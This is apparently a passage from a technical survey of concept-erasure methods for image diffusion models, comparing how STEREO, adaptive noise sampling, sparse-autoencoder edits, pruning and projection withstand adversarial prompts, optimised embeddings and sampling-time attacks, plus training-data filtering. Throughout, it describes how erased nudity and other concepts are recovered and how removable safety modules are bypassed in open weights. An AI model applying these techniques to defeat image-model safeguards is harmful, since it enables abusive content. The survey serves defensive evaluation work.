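$M$ is almost always invertible, so for any embedding from which the original model generated a nude image, some other embedding makes the edited model generate the same image. Further rounds change $M$ but leave it invertible. They can make the embeddings that still produce nude images very unlike those of real prompts, which helps if users can only type words. This fits the audit by Lu and colleagues, in which RECE resisted adversarial prompts much better than it resisted optimised embeddings.

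### STEREO searches first and erases once

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) separates the search from the final edit. The first stage alternates between erasing the concept and looking for an embedding that brings it back, and it keeps every embedding it finds. The repeated erasing ruins the model, so the second stage returns to the original weights and erases the concept once, using the collected embeddings.

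The target for this final edit combines avoidance with an anchor. Let $\Delta(p) = \epsilon_{*}(x_t,p,t)-\epsilon_{*}(x_t,t)$ be what a prompt or embedding $p$ contributes to the original network's prediction. Apart from a rescaling of part of each contribution, the target is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{*}(x_t,t) + s\Bigl[\Delta(a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta(p_i)\Bigr]$$

where $s$ sets the strength, $p_1,\dots,p_K$ are the collected embeddings and $a$ is an anchor prompt that contains the concept in a setting, such as "parachute in the sky". If the anchor contributes (3, 2) and the parachute alone contributes (0, 2), the bracket is (3, 0), which leaves only the sky.

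The erasure target matters as much as the search. For nudity, an embedding search recovered the concept from the first-stage model in 54.73% of attempts, and that model had an FID of 50.32, compared with 14.13 for the original. Srivatsan and colleagues then used three different targets to erase the collected embeddings from the original model. ESD's target gave a recovery rate of 35.78% and an FID of 38.06. The target from Ablating Concepts kept the FID at 19.85, but the recovery rate was 86.31%. STEREO's own target gave a recovery rate of 4.21% and an FID of about 15.

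The recovery rate fell from 46.31% with no collected embeddings to 8.42% with one and 4.21% with two. Two points cannot cover an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, so the edit must have generalised well beyond them. However, the first stage and the test search both use textual inversion, although with different pictures, so the 4.21% measures resistance to a kind of search already used in training.

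The next table compares several methods on nudity, as tested by Srivatsan and colleagues.

| Method | Recovery with adversarial prompt | Recovery with optimised embedding |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 43.15% | 86.31% |
| UCE | 70.52% | 70.52% |
| RECE | 53.08% | 46.31% |
| R.A.C.E | 30.68% | 83.15% |
| AdvUnlearn | 3.40% | 66.31% |
| STEREO | 4.21% | 4.21% |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO look equally strong against prompts, but only STEREO withstood the embedding search. Its advantage was smaller for Van Gogh's style, where the search succeeded in 17% of attempts against STEREO and 51.8% against AdvUnlearn. *SuMa* (2025) likewise found that AdvUnlearn and R.A.C.E failed against this search, and that STEREO resisted it but reduced image quality.

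Absolute recovery rates vary widely between studies. Zhang and colleagues reported that an embedding search recovered the concept of a tench, a kind of fish, from AdvUnlearn in 24% of cases, while Srivatsan and colleagues reported 91%. The two groups used different test images and perhaps searches of different strength.

STEREO's repeated searches take much longer than a closed-form edit, and Srivatsan and colleagues warn that the method may have trouble erasing several concepts at once. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) found that adding STEREO's first stage to a different erasure method could further improve robustness.

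### Erasure that depends on the random seed

All these searches change the text. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a user generates an image again with the same prompt. The software draws new starting noise each time, usually from a number called the seed. They assume that the user doesn't optimise the prompt or the noise, or interfere with the sampler, so their threat model applies to ordinary users of a hosted service.

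They tested 200 prompts that tend to produce nudity, first with one fixed seed each and then with 20 random seeds. For prompts that had produced no nudity with the fixed seed, nudity appeared in 4% to 25% of the new images, depending on which of four erasure methods had edited the model. They call this "probabilistic forgetting". Their headline figure of 55% comes from Forget-Me-Not, which hardly erased nudity. With the fixed seed, nudity still appeared for 152 of the 200 prompts, compared with 169 in the unedited model.

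A test with one seed per prompt can estimate the overall failure rate. For ESD, nudity appeared in 14.0% of images with the fixed seeds and 12.8% with the random ones. But a single image is not enough to conclude that a particular prompt is safe.

Komaei Koma and colleagues explain the failures by picturing the noise space as a landscape whose height is a classifier's confidence that the resulting image shows the concept. In their account, erasure lowers the main peak but leaves smaller peaks elsewhere. Ordinary training draws starting noises at random, so most updates use noises that already don't produce the concept.

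The evidence for the landscape is a two-dimensional map of 4,000 starting noises, with the classifier's scores smoothly interpolated between them. This map doesn't show that the noises where erasure fails cluster together. Random noises with 16,384 coordinates are all roughly the same distance apart, so neighbours on the map may not be close in the original space. Smooth interpolation would also draw peaks around high scores that were unrelated. Even without clusters, training on noises where erasure still fails should teach the model more than training on safe ones.

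### Adaptive noise sampling

To concentrate on failing noises, Komaei Koma and colleagues replace the usual Gaussian distribution of starting noises $x_T$ with a tilted one:

$$U_\theta(x_T\mid c) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(x_T;0,I)\,A_\theta(x_T,c)}{Z_\theta(c)}$$

Here $A_\theta$ is the classifier's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the image generated from $x_T$ shows the concept, and $Z_\theta$ is the average of $A_\theta$ over ordinary noises. The tilted distribution weights each noise more heavily in proportion to how strongly it still triggers the concept.

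Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method draws ordinary noises and weights them. At each step it generates an image from each of 20 noises, scores the images, and keeps the four with the highest scores. It adds fresh noise to these four images and applies the chosen erasure loss to them, multiplied by the weight

$$w = \frac{A_\theta(x_T,c)}{\hat{Z}+\gamma}$$

where $\hat{Z}$ is the average score of the 20 images. In this formula $\gamma$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the four highest scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 and the rest are zero. The first image then supplies about 53% of the total weight, the second 35%, and each of the others 6%.

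The method changes the training examples but not the loss, so it can be added to any erasure method that trains in steps, but not to closed-form edits such as UCE. The next table shows its effect on four erasure methods for Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of them, ACE, constrains the model's prediction for a blank prompt as well as for the concept's name.

| Method | Nudity over 20 seeds, standard | Nudity over 20 seeds, adaptive | Prompt search, standard | Prompt search, adaptive |
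|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.8% | 5.0% | 76.4% | 23.3% |
| ACE | 12.3% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| EAP | 28.6% | 16.0% | 21.7% | 15.6% |
| Receler | 17.3% | 8.2% | 19.1% | 11.9% |

The unedited model produced nudity in 85.2% of images with the same seeds. One detector guided the training and a different one counted the failures, which reduces the risk that the model only learned to evade the first detector. Human raters confirmed the improvement, but their rates differed from the detector's. They saw nudity in 24% of images from standard ESD, twice the detector's figure, and in under 3% with adaptive sampling.

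The guide does not have to be very accurate. Even when the researchers added enough noise to the training images to lower the detector's average confidence from 0.77 to 0.25, ESD with adaptive sampling failed 308 times in 4,000 images, compared with 510 for standard ESD.

The gains were smaller on newer transformer models. On Flux, the unedited model produced nudity in 39% of images, EraseAnything in 25%, and EraseAnything with adaptive sampling in 18%. For ordinary objects on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasure was already almost complete without adaptive sampling, which mainly helped preserve other objects.

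Generating and scoring 20 candidates takes 44.4 seconds per step on one GPU. The method needs fewer steps, but total training time for ACE still rose from 4 hours 40 minutes to 7 hours 20 minutes. A version that draws four noises and trains on the worst one used much less compute and got most of the benefit. It cut ACE's failures in 4,000 images from 491 to 119, while the full version cut them to 60.

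Even at the best result, a failure rate of 1.5%, a user who generated 20 images per prompt could see nudity at least once for up to 26% of prompts. The training also has trouble finding rare failures. With ACE, it covered about 10,000 noises in total, so a failure that occurs once in a million draws would almost certainly not appear. Komaei Koma and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to guarantee removal in the worst case.

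### How far the coverage extends

Training on starting noises where erasure failed also helped against searches for adversarial prompts. Adaptive sampling used no such prompts, yet it cut the success rate of a prompt search against ESD from 76.4% to 23.3%. AdvUnlearn's rate was 21.13% under the same kind of search, though on different test prompts. The drop within ESD is large enough to suggest that robustness generalised from noise to text.

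Training on text gives much less protection against searches that bypass the text. When Xiang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn on nudity, the best of five text searches succeeded in 23% of attempts, while their own search, which used a blank prompt, succeeded in 92%. Their search starts from a target picture, so part of its success may come from copying that picture. A high rate would still be expected, because AdvUnlearn never changed the U-Net that produces the image. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) also criticizes AdvUnlearn for working only in text space.

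The obvious next step is to include sampling-time optimisation in the inner search. AdvUnlearn, RECE, STEREO and adaptive noise sampling do not train against optimised starting noises or altered intermediate steps, so we can't use their running times to estimate how long this would take. The scan of 20 noises takes about 2.2 seconds per image. At that rate, thirty search steps for each of four noises would take roughly four and a half minutes per update, or about 37 hours for 500 updates, excluding gradient computation.

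### Does this go beyond redirection?

AdvUnlearn and RECE apply redirection to more inputs. AdvUnlearn leaves the U-Net able to draw the concept, so anyone with the model's files can undo the edit by restoring the original text encoder. RECE changes matrices inside the U-Net, but the change is equivalent to transforming the text embeddings before they enter it. *TEA* (2026) also trains the text encoder. It trains a discriminator to recognise safe prompts and pushes the concept's representations to the safe side of the discriminator's boundary, without assigning the concept a replacement. This may cover more phrasings than a list of adversarial prompts, but someone who bypasses the text encoder also bypasses the edit.

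STEREO could go further because, for nudity and objects, it retrains the U-Net outside the cross-attention layers. But its loss applies only to predictions for the collected embeddings and the concept's name, which is consistent with its weaker results on partly drawn images in the audit by Lu and colleagues.

Adaptive noise sampling addresses part of that weakness. Unlike plain ESD, it keeps selecting training images in which the concept still appears. Combined with ACE, it also trains the blank-prompt prediction. That combination is the most likely in this group to weaken the U-Net's own ability to draw the concept, and it had the lowest failure rates in the experiments. But the experiments did not include partly drawn images, a search with a blank prompt or a held-out model, so they cannot show whether the U-Net lost the ability or still has it but ordinary seeds and text searches seldom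 trigger it.

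## Removing a concept from internal representations

The methods described so far train the network towards a target prediction without specifying how its weights should change, so a network with a low loss may still compute the concept and merely steer away from it. An alternative is to edit the concept's internal representation, meaning the activations that encode it. If such an edit were complete, a user who steered the sampling trajectory back to a half-formed church would gain little, because the network could no longer recognise the church and finish it.

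### How activations encode a concept

Inside the U-Net, the unfinished image is a grid of vectors. In the Stable Diffusion blocks that Cywiński and Deja (2025) edit in *SAeUron*, the grid is 16 by 16 and each vector has 1,280 entries. The model can depict far more than 1,280 things, so it can't reserve one entry for each. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, cite this limited width as one reason a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A concept also usually involves many neurons, most of which serve other concepts too.

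The encoding also differs between layers. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four sampling steps. Activity related to nudity was strongest in a block that governs overall composition, rather than in a later block that refines colour and style. Suppressing one component of the activations in that composition block removed nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active components for churches was not enough to remove them.

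A prompt's embedding, by contrast, is the same in every layer and at every step. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, measured how much an edit based on embeddings might miss. Using six short prompts for each concept, they trained one simple classifier on the text embeddings and another on the cross-attention activations produced during sampling. On new, more varied prompts, the classifier trained on activations recognised the concept about five times as often as the one trained on embeddings.

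A diffusion model's activations can represent a concept even in a run that doesn't receive the prompt. Cywiński and Deja collected activations only from the blank-prompt run of classifier-free guidance, and a classifier could still tell from them which object the model was generating. The classifier became more accurate as the image took shape. The network was detecting the object in the unfinished image, and it would do the same if a search had put the object there.

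### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Cywiński and Deja use

$$z = \text{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector at one position in the grid and $b$ is a learned offset. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ produces a vector much longer than $x$, and TopK keeps its $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The training loss is

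$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term measures the error in reconstructing $x$ from the few chosen features. The second measures this error for features that have long been inactive, which keeps them from falling out of use.

Nothing in this loss refers to concepts, so Cywiński and Deja look for the relevant features afterwards. They score feature $i$ for concept $c$ by

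$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}$$

where $\mu_i(c)$ is the feature's average activation on images of the concept and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ its average on other images. A feature that supplies 3% of all activation on churches and 0.2% elsewhere scores 0.028. On average, the method selects about two features per object.

During sampling, the autoencoder sits between two blocks of the U-Net. When a selected feature is more active than usual, the method replaces its activation $z_i$ with $z_i' = \gamma\,\mu_i(c)\,z_i$, where $\gamma$ is negative. It also adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the vector passed to the next block is

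$$x' = x + \sum_{i\in F}(z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$$

where $F$ is the set of selected features and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. With $z_i = 2$, $\mu_i(c) = 1.5$ and $\gamma = -1$, the new activation is −3, and $x$ moves by five units against the feature's direction. The edit therefore goes past zero and pushes the activation to the opposite side. This resembles ESD's target, applied to an activation instead of the predicted noise, and it too depends on first detecting the concept. Any part of the concept outside the selected features passes through unchanged.

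### Tests of SAeUron

Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. After they erased a style, a classifier failed to recognise it in 96.8% of images that should have shown it, and recognised the other styles with 98.7% accuracy. SAeUron averaged 97.9% across these two measures and accuracy on objects, compared with 91.2% for ESD. For erasing objects, SAeUron averaged 83.7%, compared with 94.3% for SalUn, which fine-tunes a selected part of the weights.

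One of Cywiński and Deja's checks suggests that two features are too few to contain all the information about an object. When they gave a classifier the same number of features chosen at random, it still identified the object much more often than chance. They read this as a sign that the autoencoder had learned meaningful visual attributes. It also means that many features the method doesn't change contain information about the object.

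*SAeUron* tested robustness with an adversarial prompt search and reported a minimal loss of erasure. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of search on objects and found a large loss. A classifier detected the erased object in 16.3% of SAeUron's images before the search and in 65.8% after it.

### One feature for each concept

Cassano and colleagues blame feature splitting, in which the autoencoder divides one concept among several features. Their method, SAEmnesia, starts from a trained autoencoder and continues its training with labels taken from the prompts. Each concept gets the feature with the highest score, and a new term in the loss rewards that feature for responding:

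$$L_{\text{CA}} = -\log\sigma(v_{i_c})$$

where $v_{i_c}$ is the assigned feature's value before TopK and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Further terms keep the activations sparse and discourage features for objects from rising and falling together with features for styles.

For "flowers", the highest feature score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. The average result for objects on UnlearnCanvas was 91.5%, compared with 82.3% when Cassano and colleagues reran SAeUron, though SalUn stayed ahead. Tuning meant trying seven settings instead of 210, because only the strength of the suppression remained to be chosen. The advantage over SAeUron grew when they erased nine objects one after another, with erasure succeeding in 92.4% of cases, compared with 64% for SAeUron.

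The prompt search still raised the share of images with the erased object from 2.4% to 42.5%. A second attack, which works without access to the model's internals, barely changed SAEmnesia's results.

The extra training concentrates the concept inside the autoencoder and leaves the diffusion model unchanged, including the neurons that together draw flowers. Cassano and colleagues describe it as an advantage that detaching the autoencoder restores the original model exactly. This may be an advantage for a hosted service, where the operator decides what runs. But with an open-weight release, anyone can leave the autoencoder out, just as users could switch off the filter in the first Stable Diffusion. The same is true of SAeUron and the method in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which organises patterns of features by concept instead of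 assigning one feature to each.

Such modules also slow the generation of every image. Cywiński and Deja put the delay at 10%, but Xiahou and colleagues measured 73% for SAeUron on SDXL-Turbo.

### Writing the correction into the weights

Concept Acupuncturist, published in October 2026, uses autoencoders to prepare the training data and then discards them. It scores features in four blocks of the U-Net, with autoencoders that other researchers had already trained, and picks the block that contains the highest-scoring feature. For prompts that name the concept, it multiplies the relevant features by a negative factor and decodes the result, which gives a corrected output for that block. It then fine-tunes the block to produce this output without help:

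$$L = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\lVert f_\theta(h)-h'\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\neg c}\,\lVert f_\theta(h)-f_{*}(h)\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the block's input, $h'$ is the corrected output, $f_\theta$ is the block being trained, and $f_{*}$ is the original block. The second term keeps the block's behaviour steady on other prompts.

Xiahou and colleagues used Concept Acupuncturist to erase nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes from SDXL-Turbo. With one sampling step, a classifier did not detect the erased concept in 80.0% of images on average, compared with 43.7% for SAeUron and 17.8% for the unedited model, where missed detections reflect only poor images or classifier errors. The rate was lowest for parachutes, at 45.6%. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAeUron did slightly better than Concept Acupuncturist (97.4% against 95.4%), but its images were far worse, with an FID of 267 against 82.

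An edit of this kind ships with the weights, so nobody can simply unplug it. Its reach is still limited, because each block adds an update to its input:

$$h_{\text{out}} = h + T(h,e)$$

where $e$ is the text embedding and $T$ the update. The method corrects only the update. If the unfinished picture already shows a church, earlier blocks will have written that into $h$, and it carries on to the next block except for whatever the reversed features happen to cancel.

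Xiahou and colleagues also scored the edited networks from 0 to 1 on how much the 20 most active features changed on prompts with the concept and how much they stayed the same on other prompts. Their own method averaged 0.90 and UCE averaged 0.57. An unchanged network would score 0.5, as would one in which every leading feature changed on both kinds of prompt. They acknowledge that the score may favour methods based on autoencoders. The score covers only the block associated with the concept, which is the block they trained, and does not measure copies of the concept elsewhere in the network.

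Their robustness tests only used adversarial prompts. Prompts like those UnlearnDiffAtk generates brought back nudity in 6.0% of cases, compared with 18.1% for SAeUron. However, these prompts transfer poorly between models, and even the unedited SDXL-Turbo produced nudity for just 36.6% of them.

### Pruning the weights a concept uses

In Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, the edit consists of setting weights to zero, without any training. It targets the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the grid separately, and scores every weight in the second matrix of each such layer:

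$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, and $X_j$ contains the values of input $j$ over a set of prompts. A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is often strong.

Chavhan and colleagues compute the scores twice, once for prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and once for the same prompts without the style. They select a weight if its score with the style is among the highest in its row of the weight matrix and also exceeds its score without the style. For example, a weight of −0.5 whose input has a norm of 6 with the style and 4 without it scores 3 and 2, so it is selected if 3 is among the highest scores in its row. They repeat this at each of the first ten of 50 sampling steps and set to zero every weight selected at any of those steps, about 0.12% of the model.

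Of 4,703 mostly indirect prompts, the number that produced nudity fell from 796 to 47. Across ten object classes, a classifier recognised the erased object in 1.8% of images, compared with 2.7% for UCE. Erasing one dog breed also removed a few other breeds.

ConceptPrune's resistance to adversarial prompts varied a lot by concept. An adversarial prompt search recovered Van Gogh's style in 2% of attempts, churches in 22% and nudity in 64.8%, compared with 32%, 60% and 76.1% for ESD. Xiahou and colleagues later reported a rate of only 1.4% for nudity after ConceptPrune, but they used prompts that transfer poorly.

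A zeroed weight stays at zero for every prompt and noise level, so pruning depends less on the concept's name than UCE does. But the method still uses the name to choose which weights to prune. It also examines only the early steps, so it will miss a weight that matters only for finishing a church that is already half drawn. Zhang, Ding and colleagues found in *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) that pruned models can also retain traces of what was pruned.

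### Projecting out the concept's directions

If a concept occupies a few directions in a vector space, one can remove it by subtracting each vector's component along those directions. *CURE* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) does this in about two seconds. It finds the main directions of the concept's text embeddings by singular value decomposition, then builds the subtraction into the matrices that compute keys and values. To limit damage to other concepts, it also uses a second set of directions, taken from concepts worth keeping.

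Apart from a weighting that makes CURE remove a concept's weaker directions less completely, the operation is

$$E = I - P_F(I-P_R)$$

where $P_F$ projects a vector onto the directions to forget and $P_R$ onto those to retain.

Take two coordinates, with the direction (0.6, 0.8) for "church" and (1, 0) for "tower", which we want to keep. Without protection, the edit is $I-P_F$. It sends "church" to (0, 0) but changes "tower" to (0.64, −0.48). With protection, "tower" stays at (1, 0), while "church" becomes (0.216, 0.288), which is 0.36 times the original vector. For a single erased direction $f$ of length 1, the formula gives

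$$E f = \lVert P_R f\rVert^2 f$$

so the surviving fraction is the squared overlap with the protected directions, here $0.6^2$. Only a concept with no such overlap disappears entirely. Otherwise the edited matrix in this example remains invertible and, as with RECE, some other embedding still produces the old output.

Protecting more concepts should therefore weaken erasure, and Moon and colleagues observed this. When they took the directions from text embeddings and raised the number of protected prompts from 0 to 180, Pikachu soon reappeared. *HOSE* (November 2026), a closed-form method, confines its update to directions perpendicular to the retained embeddings, so it also cannot remove any part of the harmful concept that lies within the retained directions.

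Moon and colleagues' own method, CASE, takes its directions from cross-attention activations, separately for each layer. With CASE, Pikachu returned more gradually. CASE applies the operator to the output of the key and value matrices. A cross-attention output is a weighted average of value vectors, so projecting every value also projects the average, whatever the prompt. Moon and colleagues protected nothing when they erased nudity, so no embedding can put the removed directions back into a cross-attention output, a guarantee that RECE does not offer.

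Moon and colleagues also tested CURE and CASE with optimised embeddings and added noise, leaving the edited weights fixed. The table gives recovery rates for nudity.

| Method | Adversarial prompt search | Optimised embedding | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 95.8% | 64.1% | 43.3% |
| UCE | 99.2% | 51.4% | 43.3% |
| CURE | 98.3% | 32.4% | 60.0% |
| CASE | 34.7% | 23.2% | 3.3% |

Das Biswas and colleagues claim enhanced robustness for CURE, which is hard to reconcile with the 98.3% result. CASE did much better, but its 3.3% rate for added noise is probably a single image, since all the rates for added noise are multiples of 1/30. CASE also harmed neighbouring concepts more than CURE did.

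The prompt search could not restore the directions that CASE had removed, so the 34.7% must reflect nudity that reached the picture some other way. CASE removes only enough directions to cover 95% of the variation in the activations it samples, so some of the concept may lie outside them. The self-attention and feed-forward layers, which CASE does not modify, may also have contributed.

### Why suppressed knowledge can return

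Nobody can check directly what an edit has left in the weights of a large model, so Kodama and colleagues studied two-layer networks small enough to inspect. Each network learned to recognise whether an input satisfies at least one of several clauses, where a clause is a group of variables that must all be true. Each clause stands in for a concept, and the weights show which neurons detect it.

When a clause was erased with gradient ascent or task vectors until the network no longer detected it at all, the weights that encoded it hardly moved. The cosine distance between the old and new weight patterns was below 0.02, where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated.

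Next they trained the edited networks only on the other clauses. When the clauses shared no variables, the erased clause came back in 83% of runs if it had been erased with task vectors and 46% if it had been erased with gradient ascent. When clauses shared variables, these figures rose to 100% and 83%.

For example, suppose a neuron receives an input of 4.0 for clause A and 4.4 for clause B, and responds to anything above 3.9. Erasing A raises the threshold to 4.1. The neuron now misses A and still detects B, but with a margin of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Training on B alone restores the margin by lowering the threshold, and once the threshold drops below 4.0, the neuron detects A again. This training never included A, so the knowledge of A must have remained in the weights. A concept's return after training on other data is therefore better evidence of incomplete erasure than its return after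 training on the concept itself.

Kodama and colleagues compared how the weights changed during erasure and recovery to see whether recovery reversed the erasure or just changed the weights randomly. After erasure with task vectors, nearly all of the change during recovery lay along the same line as the change during erasure. They conclude that recovery is a directed reversal. Random drift does look unlikely, but the design of the task may account for part of the alignment. All variables in a clause play the same role, so any training will tend to change their weights by similar amounts, and two such changes are parallel whatever caused them.

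Distillation was the exception. A new network, started from random weights, learned to imitate the old one on data without the target clause. Its weights did not resemble the original pattern, and training it on other clauses restored the target in 6% of runs with shared variables and in no runs without them. Such a network is close to a held-out model, since it never learned the clause.

Kodama and colleagues studied a two-layer network, which is much simpler than Stable Diffusion, and did not test pruning, projection or autoencoders. But those methods also change only a small part of a network, and the remaining weights still fit the erased concept.

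### Resisting sampling-time optimisation

A person who controls the whole sampler can blank the prompt, start from a half-finished picture and choose the noise level at which to begin. To withstand that, a representation edit has to work under all these conditions. The methods meet them to different degrees:

| Method | Part edited | Form of the edit | Tests beyond adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
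| SAeUron | Features after one block | Removable module | None |
| SAEmnesia | Usually one feature | Removable module | None |
| Concept Acupuncturist | One block | Weights | None |
| ConceptPrune | Feed-forward layers | Weights | Recovery by changing the weights |
| CURE | Keys and values | Weights | Embedding search, added noise |
| CASE | Keys and values | Weights | Embedding search, added noise |

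CURE and CASE depend most heavily on the prompt because they edit only the pathway through which text influences the image. If the prompt is blank and a church is already taking shape, the unedited self-attention and feed-forward layers process it as before. SAeUron responds to the image's activations in both the blank and prompted runs, so its design suits this case better, as long as the module is in place.

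The noise level matters because a concept's encoding changes as the image forms. SAeUron scores its features separately at each step. To reduce artefacts in their sample images, Cassano and colleagues applied SAEmnesia only during the last 25 of 50 steps, but an image's layout largely forms before then. ConceptPrune selects weights using only the early steps, so its selection doesn't account for later changes in the encoding.

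The hardest part of removing a concept is dealing with redundant copies of it. Suppose four blocks carry equally strong signals for "church" and an edit removes 90% of the signal from one of them. The network keeps 77.5% of the total signal, which may be enough to generate a church. An edit to all four blocks would have to find the concept in each, including in features that respond to it only weakly, which are the most likely to represent other concepts too.

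A developer could look for surviving copies of the concept by training new classifiers on the edited network's activations, block by block and at several noise levels, while the network processes partly denoised images of churches with a blank prompt. Accurate classification would be evidence of retention only if the classifiers did better on the edited network than on one trained without churches. No such comparison exists for any of the six methods.

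## Keeping a concept out of the training data

A network trained without pictures of churches would provide the comparison missing from tests of activation editing. Leaving a concept out of the training data is also an erasure method for developers who can afford the training, because a search over the sampling trajectory cannot recover what the network never learned. But in practice, filters miss some pictures of a concept, and a network can sometimes draw things it has never seen.

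### How filters fail in both directions

Developers usually filter with a classifier that gives each image $x$ a score $s(x)$ for unwanted content, and they keep the image only if $s(x)<\tau$. Lowering the cut-off $\tau$ lets fewer unwanted images through but discards more harmless ones.

OpenAI set a strict cut-off when filtering the training data for DALL·E 2, the image model it released in 2022. It reasoned that a developer can always train a model on something new later, but that removing what it has learned is much harder. Its classifiers for violent and sexual images started from a few hundred labelled examples per category. Staff then labelled images that the classifiers had flagged, which reduced false alarms. To find images the classifiers had missed, they took unwanted images that the classifiers tended to get wrong and searched the unlabelled data for similar ones. The final filters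 removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that broke no rules.

Combining detectors also reduces misses. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training image models, used three and dropped any image that at least one flagged. If three detectors each missed 10% of unwanted images independently, only 0.1% would get past all of them, although their false alarms would add up. Real detectors tend to miss some of the same images, so the gain is smaller. The detectors and an earlier check against a vetted list together removed 2.1% of MONET's images, leaving 118.6 million.

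### What filtering did to Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E

The first Stable Diffusion was trained on web data that contained substantial sexual content. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI trained a new model from scratch on filtered data. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes the filter's cut-off, 0.1 on the scale of an existing detector, as conservative.

The filter only partly worked. In Gandikota and colleagues' comparison, the retrained model still produced far more images with exposed body parts than the model edited with ESD-u. But that test used ordinary prompts, on which redirection does well, so it doesn't show which model would better withstand a search for inputs that bring the concept back.

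Filtering also made the model worse at generating pictures of people. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Within weeks, the company loosened the filter and fine-tuned the model on the larger dataset to produce version 2.1.

Users of version 2.0 also noticed that they could no longer imitate Greg Rutkowski, a painter whose name was popular in prompts. Fortune (2022) and The Decoder reported that Stability AI had not removed artists from the data. The company had switched to a new text encoder, so the model may have learned Rutkowski's style without connecting it to his name, which is much the same condition that UCE produces on purpose.

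To study the side effects of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and violent content. But when prompted for "a ceo", it drew almost only men, while the unfiltered copy drew some women. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the web data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

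To correct this, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and multiplied each remaining image's training loss by

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. With these weights, the frequencies of both words came within about 1% of their original values. But reweighting can only rebalance the images that remain, so it can't restore something harmless if the filter removed every picture of it.

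For its next model, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters and added narrower ones for the worst material. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that this enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against images of women. An early version could still produce sexual content, so the company also screened prompts and finished images.

### Filtering in current open-weight models

Filtering is now common, but developers seldom publish enough detail to judge it. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of models that generate images in a few steps, notes that the developers of these models usually disclose little about their training data. Black Forest Labs put its FLUX 3 model on the European market in July 2026, and the company's *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) mentions filtering for harmful and illegal content only in general terms.

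The company has published more about the earlier FLUX.2. It filtered nudity, pornography and known child abuse material from the training data, then fine-tuned the models several times to suppress the same kinds of content. An outside firm, Cinder, tested them with about 3,800 prompts, some accompanied by photographs. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that they had less than a tenth as many failures as other leading open-weight models.

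The same tests suggest that filtering alone did not achieve this. The company had filtered the training data for the earlier checkpoints, but later fine-tuning still reduced failures by 77–98% compared with those checkpoints. We can't tell how much the filter contributed without an unfiltered FLUX.2 for comparison.

For video models, the evidence comes from patterns of use. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted search results for ten open-weight model families. One family accounted for 40% of the results on forums for sexual content, compared with 16% on ordinary forums. They argue that developers who release capable models without filtering or other safeguards foreseeably contribute to abuse. But search counts also reflect a model's quality and popularity, so they don't isolate the effect of the training data.

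### How many images teach a concept

The number of images a filter can safely miss depends on how many a model needs to learn the concept. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, call the number needed the imitation threshold. Measuring it directly would mean training many models on different numbers of images of the same concept, which they estimate would cost about $10 million for a single concept with 100,000 available images.

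Instead, they compared different concepts within existing models. They chose 400 names for each of four groups: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. To count the training images of each, they searched captions for the name and used a recognition model to discard pictures that didn't show the person or style. On average, only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a concept contained it.

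They then generated 1,000 images per name and measured how closely these resembled the training images. They sorted the names by number of training images and used a statistical algorithm to find the first point where the average resemblance jumped.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
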